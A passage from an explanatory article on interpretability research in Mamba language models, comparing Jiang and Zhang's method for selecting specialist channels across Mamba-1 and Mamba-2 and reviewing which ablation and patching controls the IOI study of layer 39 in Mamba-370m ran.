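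The contrast with the original Mamba (Mamba-1) is less clear than the paper suggests. Jiang and Zhang conclude that their selection method works in Mamba-1 because silencing the specialist channels damages the opening tokens more than silencing random ones. But they compared overlapping selections only in Mamba-2. In a 1,024-token retrieval test, the intact Mamba-1 2.8B succeeded in all 30 trials. It failed all 30 when they silenced its specialists, and also when they silenced an equal number of other channels with large time-step signals. The corresponding control in Mamba-2 2.7B did not impair retrieval.

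Concentration in one layer also depended on model size. In the 24-layer Mamba-1 130M, silencing the specialists in layer 0 alone produced 46 per cent of the damage from silencing them in all layers. In the 64-layer 2.8B model, the figure was 13 per cent. A result about one layer in Mamba-370m may likewise not hold in a larger model.

Jiang and Zhang registered their main experiments in advance, but added the comparison of overlapping sets, the joint ablations and the time-step test during revision. One registered prediction failed badly. They had expected at least three of four other measures of the state sink to agree with their choice of specialists, with an overlap above 0.4 (units in both sets divided by units in either). The overlap was only 0.07 to 0.15, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Researchers who chose a different measure would therefore have begun with mostly different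 components.

### Which controls the IOI study ran

To check any site located by one method, Jiang and Zhang recommend selecting components again with a different kind of method, then ablating the parts on which the two selections disagree. If those parts also matter, the original selection was incomplete.

The IOI study of Mamba-370m predates this advice. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran some equivalent controls:

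| Control | In the IOI study |
|---|---|
| Compare with other components of the same size | Yes: they ablated each of the 48 layers |
| Use more than one kind of ablation | Yes: resample and zero ablation |
| Intervene at different points inside the component | Yes: they patched the convolution, memory and output of layer 39 separately |
| Select components by a second method | Partly: two kinds of search included layer 39, but they did not ablate the differences between the resulting sets |
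| Ablate candidates separately and together | Partly: they removed layers cumulatively, but did not test which layers could replace layer 39 |
| Repeat on different text | Partly: they used new prompts, but from the same few templates |

Comparing layer 39 with every other layer is stronger than comparing it with random ones, because the result is unlikely to depend on an unlucky choice of controls. The name-swap experiments are also more specific than an ablation, because they led the model to a chosen answer. A study listed by MATS, a research training programme, argues that patching part of a model's activity needs further evidence before it can count as a faithful explanation. Its successful example is IOI, where earlier circuit analysis had already indicated where to look. The ablations provide similar support for the name swaps in layer 39.

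Several places along one route can pass a swap test. Changing "Lucas" to "Martha" in the prompt changes the answer, and so does replacing the memory of layer 39 a few tokens later. Each result shows that information about the name passes through that place, but doesn't rule out that the rest of the model can carry it another way.

The most useful missing control would be to repeat the cross-talk search with layer 39 kept corrupted throughout. If no combination of the other 47 layers could restore the task, layer 39 would be irreplaceable on those prompts. Otherwise, the layers found by the original search would be one of several workable sets.

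Jiang and Zhang suspect that several selections pass in Mamba-2 because each head uses one time step for many channels. Mamba-370m has a separate time step for every channel, so by their account the problem should be milder in that model. However, when they grouped the channels of Mamba-1 2.8B at random, the groups did not resemble Mamba-2's heads, and the two architectures differ in other ways that could matter. The retrieval result in Mamba-1 is another reason not to assume that layer 39 is the only possible site.
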